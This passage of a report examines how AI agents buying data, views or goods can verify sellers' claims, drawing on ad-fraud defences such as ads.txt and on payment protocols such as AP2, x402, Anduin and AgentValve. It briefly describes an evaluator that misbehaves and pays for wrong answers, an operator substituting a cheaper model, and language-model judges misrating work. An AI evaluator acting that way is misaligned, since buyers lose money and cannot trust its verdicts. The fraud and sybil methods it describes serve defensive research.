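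Finally, the evaluator may not be the one the buyer intended. A seller might slip its own evaluator into the contract, or the evaluator's operator might replace an expensive model with a cheap one. The Agentic Risk Standard ties every later step to a signed agreement, which would expose a change to the agreed terms. It doesn't help a buyer whose agent signed the wrong terms, and an operator can still use the right signature while running the wrong model. Hardware attestation can help show which model ran, but it doesn't help if the buyer's agent accepted a bad evaluator.

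Even an honest evaluator may be better at some jobs than others, as Edelman and Brandi found with the people who police affiliates.

### When the check costs more than the purchase

Many purchases by agents cost a cent or less, and a careful check can cost far more. If a fifth of a data seller's answers are worthless, a perfect check of a one-cent purchase saves an average of 0.2 cents, so it isn't worth paying 20 cents for.

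An agent can check a few purchases at random and rely on the seller's deposit to discourage cheating on the rest. Checking one purchase in a thousand costs an average of 0.02 cents across all purchases, or 2 per cent of the price. A seller that fakes everything then collects $9.99, on average, for each check that catches it, so a $10 deposit is just enough to deter it. If the agent checks one purchase in a hundred, a $1 deposit is enough.

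The deposit also has to cover whatever the seller can take before the first check is finished. A dishonest seller that bills 100,000 one-cent calls in a few minutes takes $1,000, so losing a $10 deposit would not deter it. Honest sellers can lose deposits when the checker makes mistakes. If 2 per cent of checks wrongly fail an honest seller, it loses about 2 per cent of its revenue at either rate of checking, because rarer checks require a larger deposit.

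Paying in small steps avoids some of this. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets an agent put money into escrow once and then sign a voucher for each use of a service. A buyer that notices a bad answer can stop signing and lose only the price of a call or two. An agent could also keep a monthly account with a regular seller and pay after using the service, though agents using x402 normally pay first.

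These methods all assume that the most a buyer can lose is what it pays. An agent might pay one cent for a stock quote and use it in a $50,000 trade. TessPay's lighter checks for purchases under $10 would apply, even though a 20-cent check or a second quote from an unrelated seller would be well worth the money.

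## Which ways of proving where a number came from carry over to agents?

Delays and deposits deter a dishonest seller only if someone can eventually show that its number was wrong, which requires records. Advertisers have built several kinds of records, and developers of agent payments are now building close equivalents. Most of these help a buyer learn who issued a number and whether anyone changed it, but few show whether the parties were independent, and even fewer show whether the event would have happened anyway.

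*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists what a record must contain before a later decision, such as releasing a payment, can rely on it. For a clip's view count, that would include the video, the period, the rule for what counts as a view, the firm that did the counting, the evidence behind the total, the assumptions (for example, that the platform's logs are complete) and the likely size of the error. A web page that shows "200,000 views" leaves out nearly all of this. An agent would need the counting rule in particular, because a platform can keep two different counts of the same video, as YouTube did.

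### Lists of authorised sellers

In domain spoofing, which is related to placement laundering, a seller offers ad space on a well-known site without having any to sell. Digiday's *Study* describes a test in which large publishers checked what ad space was for sale under their names. In the worst case, only one in 400 of the video impressions on offer was genuine.

IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt in May 2017 to stop impostors from claiming to sell a website's ad space. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) explains the format. A publisher puts a text file at a fixed address on its own website. Each line names an exchange, gives an account number on that exchange, and states whether the publisher owns the account ("DIRECT") or has hired another firm to run it ("RESELLER"). An impostor can't edit the file to add its own account.

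Two further records extend the check. Exchanges publish a file called sellers.json, which names the company behind each account number. The supply chain object travels with each offer of ad space, and every firm that handles the offer adds its own entry. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes buyers combining the three before they bid. In outline, a buyer does the following:

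1. It reads the site, the exchange and the account number in the offer.
2. It checks that the site's ads.txt file lists that account at that exchange.
3. It looks up the account in the exchange's sellers.json to see whom it would be paying.
4. It checks the other firms in the supply chain object in the same way.

Publishers took up ads.txt quickly. Bashir and colleagues fetched the files of the 100,000 most popular websites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019. By the end, 62 per cent of the sites that auctioned ad space had one. Google had given publishers a strong reason to adopt ads.txt, since buyers on its exchange would by default stop buying space that the file couldn't confirm. Authorised sellers sold the vast majority of the auctioned ads in the study. But exchanges still sold space on sites without a file, and only 59 per cent of the publishers selling through Google had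 one. The researchers could not measure whether fraud fell. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) retrieved valid files from 31 per cent of 7,727 publishers, though that sample may include sites that don't auction ads.

The files contain many mistakes. In the 2019 study, more than half of the 2,381 exchange names publishers listed did not exist, often because of a typing error such as "rubicnproject.com". *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) found that publishers and ad networks gave different descriptions of over 26,000 account numbers from 421 networks. *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (2026) calls the three records mandatory, but the 2024 study concludes that they can't prevent this kind of fraud on their own because nobody enforces them.

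Accurate files can mislead too. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) gives the example of a respectable sports site that lets a low-quality imitator use its exchange account number for a share of the revenue. The imitator lists that number in its own ads.txt file, the exchange's file confirms the number, and every basic check succeeds. A buyer could reject any site whose name doesn't match the account holder's, but that would also exclude the sports site's honest sister site about basketball.

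Such sharing is widespread. Some of it is legitimate, because exchanges let agencies sell ad space for many small publishers through one account. The study found 79,000 account numbers that appeared in the files of more than one popular site. Page loads on 669 misinformation sites revealed 297 shared accounts in use, at least 203 of them shared by unrelated owners. Misinformation sites with an ads.txt file carried ads from twice as many brands, on average, as those without one. Buyers seem to have treated the file as a mark of quality, although any site can publish one.

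A dishonest firm can also get onto an honest publisher's list. AdExchanger's *By Sneaking Into Ads.txt Files, The 404bot Cost Advertisers $15 Million* describes a two-year scheme that served 1.5 billion video ads, at a cost to advertisers of about one cent each. And a list of authorised firms doesn't show which page an ad appeared on. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* found major exchanges serving ads on sites owned by the newspaper group Gannett when the address in the offer didn't match the page's.

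The method would suit agents that buy data. A weather service could publish its payment address on its own website, and a marketplace could separately publish the name of the company behind that address. An agent that found that the two records agreed would know it wasn't paying an impostor. Existing registries mostly let sellers describe themselves. Sun and colleagues submitted eight feedback records to the ERC-8004 registry software, seven of them with missing or contradictory links to a task or payment. The registry accepted all eight. A separate program that compared the links accepted only the consistent one, so checking is feasible, but someone other than the registry has to do it.

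### Signed mandates and receipts

Agent payment systems use digital signatures to record what each party agreed to in a particular sale, which a list of permitted sellers doesn't show. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) collects these signatures in a fixed order, which *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) illustrates with a purchase of running shoes. The user signs an "intent mandate" that names the model and size. The agent asks shops for offers and fills a cart, and the chosen shop signs a "cart mandate". The user's digital wallet then signs a "payment mandate" that authorises a particular card to pay for that cart.

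Version 0.2 rearranges this into one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment, each with a receipt. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes them as evidence for disputes. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the shared online checkout standard UCP, explains that the buyer's side signs a document that already contains the shop's signature, so neither side can change the terms later. A user who won't be present signs limits in advance. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, requires whoever verifies the purchase to check that it falls within those limits.

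These signatures would settle many ordinary disputes. A shop that signed a cart at $120 can't claim the price was $150, and a user who signed a $200 limit can't deny having set it. But the signatures don't make the shop's claims true. The shop controls the product descriptions that the agent reads before filling the cart, and *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 checks the cryptography, not whether the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. AP2 also doesn't show that the buyer got what they paid for, so *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) had to create a separate delivery statement for its experiments.

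x402 has an optional extension that does cover delivery, after a fashion. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the seller's server signs its terms when it asks for payment and signs a receipt when it returns a successful response. The seller is therefore the one certifying that it delivered.

A platform's signature on a view count proves who issued the count, but not who watched. Suppose a video platform signs the statement "Video 81 received 200,000 views from 1 to 7 December." If the clipper changes the figure to 300,000, the signature no longer matches and the agent rejects it. But the signature still matches when bots made 150,000 of the original 200,000 views. At $1 per thousand views, the agent then pays $200, of which $150 is for bot views. Signing every view separately wouldn't fix this, because the bot views would have valid signatures too.

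The platform's signature still has some value, because the platform can't later deny having issued the figure. If an audit finds that the figure included bots and the contract promises a refund, the agent can use the signed figure as evidence. A clipper's signature on the same figure would be much less useful, since the clipper has no reputation to lose and may have no money to refund.

The proof also depends on what the parties sign. Sun and colleagues tested x402's reference software by introducing faults. In one test, an authorisation to pay for one resource also bought a different resource at the same price, until they made the payer sign the request. In both tests where the server took payment first and the service then failed, the payment was not reversed.

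### Attestation by devices, chips and witnesses

A signature can come from a machine instead of a person or firm. For example, a phone can use a key installed by its maker to sign a statement that it is genuine and running an unaltered copy of an app. An advertiser that accepted only clicks with such a statement would exclude simple scripts but would have to trust the phone's maker and the app's developer.

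An app may be fraudulent even if nobody has altered it. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) studied full-screen ads that open when the phone moves. The motion data that could show whether anyone had moved the phone often stays on the device and isn't kept. Security experts took apart 100 of the apps that the paper's detector had flagged for fraud. In all 100, the fraudulent code was in the ad network's software kit, not the developer's own code. A statement that each app was unaltered would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed the fraud, because the fraudulent code was in the original app. Hidden pay-per-view pages would also pass this check, because they load on real people's devices.

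Device attestation could help an agent that hires people. If a phone signed each photograph with the time and place, a worker would find it harder to pass off an old picture of a shopfront as new. The worker could still photograph a print or a screen, so the agent might ask for something unpredictable, such as a picture from a particular corner taken within the next ten minutes.

Secure hardware does for a server roughly what the phone's key does for an app. Part of the processor runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying that program. If a platform ran its counting software this way, a buyer could confirm that the published program had produced the total. The buyer would still have to trust the chip's maker, the program and the logs the platform fed into it. The chip's security can also fail. In 2018, the researchers who discovered the Foreshadow flaw extracted the signing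 keys from Intel processors and could forge such statements.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or asking others to trust a chip. A platform could prove that exactly 200,000 entries in its log meet its definition of a view, while keeping its viewers' identities private. But as Sun and colleagues stress, the proof is only as strong as the statement it proves, and no one knows how to express "a person watched this" as a calculation.

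Where such a formula exists, the method works very well. Sun and colleagues tested a blockchain escrow on tasks with a single correct answer, a digital fingerprint of a document. When payment depended on an evaluator's approval and the evaluator misbehaved, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of 16 right ones. When a program checked the answers and the seller could call it directly, the escrow paid for all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

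Most purchases need judgement instead. The same study asked language models to approve or reject 120 answers that people had already rated. One of the more careful models, Qwen3.6 Plus, approved 16 of the 72 answers below the chosen standard and failed to approve 25 of the 48 that met it. Attesting that this model gave a verdict wouldn't make the verdict more accurate.

None of the hardware or proof systems that Sun and colleagues assessed authenticates how much computing a job consumed. An agent that pays by usage, for example by the second, would know which program ran but would still rely on the seller's measurement of how much computing it used.

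A third kind of attestation covers what a web page displayed. In an ordinary encrypted session, the visitor's browser holds the same keys as the server, so the visitor could forge a transcript without detection. If an independent witness takes part in the session, the visitor can prove what the server sent. This would guard against a clipper who edits a private statistics page before recording the screen. The agent would have to trust the witness not to collude with the clipper, and it would learn only that the platform displayed 200,000 views.

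### Reputation that costs money to fake

None of these records shows whether two parties are independent. Payment counts and open ratings can't reliably show it either, because they are too easy to fake. Two systems published in 2026 are meant to fix this by counting only support that reaches a seller through parties the buyer already has reason to trust.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers from records of x402 payments. Suppose an agent has paid $4 to a weather service and is considering a map service it has never used. Anduin looks for other buyers who have paid both services and uses their payments to rate the map service. In this example, one buyer paid $8 to each service and another paid $1 to each. The simplest version treats each payment as a pipe that can carry the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from the agent to the weather service, on to the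 other buyers and then to the map service. The result is 4, because the first pipe can carry only $4. A second version calculates the flow through each buyer separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. A third widens the first pipe according to how many buyers support the map service, which gives 8.

A fraudster can create a thousand wallets that pay his fake map service, and the money returns to him. But his wallets count only if they have also paid the weather service, and he doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions, his rating can't exceed what he pays to sellers the agent already uses, however many wallets he has. The proof assumes that he controls none of those sellers and that no honest buyer has ever paid him.

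They tested this on 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers first paid an established seller in the 30 days after a cutoff date. The table shows how often each method ranked that seller first, out of 381 candidates on average, and what a fraudster would have to spend to reach the top for all 813 buyers or just their top 25.

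| Method | Ranked the right seller first | Cost of reaching first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a seller with the agent | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, third version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts about as well as the second method and costs 23 times as much to capture. That cost, $8,259, is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Some targets are much cheaper, though. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place in its ranking would cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. A fraudster who expected to divert more than the attack cost would still profit. He would also receive real weather data, which he might be able to use or resell.

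"Right" here means the seller the buyer went on to pay, whether or not that seller did good work. The researchers removed only payments from a wallet to itself, so some of the 813 buyers could be part of the closed groups that Ling and colleagues found on the same network. Anduin can't rate anything for a new buyer, and it can't rate a new seller until a connected buyer has tried that seller. When several agents or sellers share a wallet, their histories are mixed together, much as they are with shared account numbers in ads.txt. The work comes from Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use.

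*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the payment instead of ranking the seller. Each participant extends limited trust to others, like a credit limit, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits can carry it from buyer to seller. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports back. A good report frees it for the next payment, and a bad one uses it up.

Suppose honest participants have extended $10 of trust to each of two accounts that a fraudster controls. His accounts can extend each other millions in trust, but every payment to them from honest buyers has to cross one of those two $10 links, so these buyers can have at most $20 at risk with him at any moment. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, the researchers added up to 10,000 fake identities and the limit held. Under two rules based on a seller's overall reputation, the amount at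 risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

The protection has drawbacks. The Ethereum network had only 1,055 participants, and at the loosest settings AgentValve approved half of 100 sample payments, each worth at most about $12. No method could have carried 44 of the 100, because the network's links didn't have enough capacity. On an artificial network with 8,192 participants and many more links, AgentValve approved all 100. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents in network fees, at least four times the median x402 payment of one cent. A malicious buyer can also use up honest sellers' trust by leaving false complaints. If chains can have ten links, each dollar the buyer pays to honest sellers can destroy up to $9 of that trust.

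AgentValve depends on buyers noticing that something went wrong. If a buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the system releases the trust as though the job had gone normally, and the same seller can take the money again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. An agent that buys views can't tell which ones come from bots, so it would rarely complain.

Neither system could identify fake viewers directly. Both rely on the fact that paying an honest party costs money, but watching a video is free, so a bot's view leaves no payment to trace. A platform might give more weight to views from paid accounts, though Michael Smith paid for his bots' subscriptions and still made money.

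### What shops can prove to agents

The records above help only if sellers produce them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shops currently let an agent that identifies itself read their pages, and whether those pages contain enough information to decide on a specific purchase. It also examined what would later prove the terms the agent had accepted.

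They examined an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service in detail on 29 September. Three of the four blocked the self-identified agents from the offer pages, although a browser with a person present could read those pages. None of the four published enough to confirm that an offer met the buyer's conditions. For example, the resort's nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable.

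No shop provided a signed offer before the purchase. The only record of what the agent had seen was the agent's own, which a shop could dismiss in a dispute. The benchmark ranks better kinds of evidence by the claims they can support. A shop's signature shows that it committed to the terms, and an independent witness can show that the shop displayed them at a certain time. The payment firm's records show the amount and date, and a carrier's scan shows that a parcel moved. None of this proves that the goods matched the description.

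Agents had better access to sites in the larger samples. Of 555 sites belonging to customers of two payment firms, 105 (19 per cent) had a home page that neither kind of self-identified agent could read. The share was 29 per cent for retailers and 8 per cent for sports and venue sites. Only 28 of the 429 sites that could be checked published a profile for UCP, one of the standards that can carry AP2's signed mandates.

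In October the researchers used fixed rules to assess 330 online shops. An agent could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at 18 of them. That figure may be too low, because an AI model that reviewed 192 of the verdicts on terms agreed with only 62 per cent, and most of the errors had marked shops down for omitting terms that their pages did state. The four detailed assessments also relied on a single AI rater that had helped to write the rules. Shops could fix many of the gaps without new technology, for example by stating the tax and signing the page.

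### How the practices compare

The table also includes signed agent identity, accredited measurement and holdout experiments from earlier sections. It leaves out escrow because escrow does not itself provide evidence of whether the seller met the conditions.

An asterisk marks a verdict based only on argument, not on tests of agents' purchases or payments. The other verdicts are based on laboratory tests or tests on recorded payments, except for those about payment counts and open ratings, which are based on studies of live markets.

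| Practice | Who issued the number? | Did anyone alter it? | Were the parties independent? | Would it have happened anyway? | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised-seller lists | Partly | No | No | No | Carries over with changes: seller and marketplace must each publish a list, and someone must compare them* |
| Signed mandates, offers and receipts | Yes | Yes, once signed | No | No | Carries over |
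| Signed agent identity | Only who sent the visit | No | No | No | Carries over* |
| Device attestation | Partly | Partly | No | No | Carries over with changes: more useful for photographs of work than for views* |
| Secure hardware and proofs of calculation | Yes | Yes, after the data goes in | No | No | Carries over with changes: the task needs a test that a program can run |
| Witnessed web sessions | Yes | Yes | No | No | Carries over with changes: the witness must be independent of the seller* |
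| Accredited measurement | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Carries over with changes: it needs a rule for honest agents and faster final figures* |
| Payment counts and open ratings | Partly | Yes, on a blockchain | No | No | Does not carry over |
| Reputation from payment or trust flows | No | No | Partly | No | Carries over with changes: new buyers need a starting point, and fees must fall for tiny payments |
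| Holdout experiments | No | No | No | Yes, with enough buyers | Does not carry over for a small buyer alone; might if many pooled their results* |
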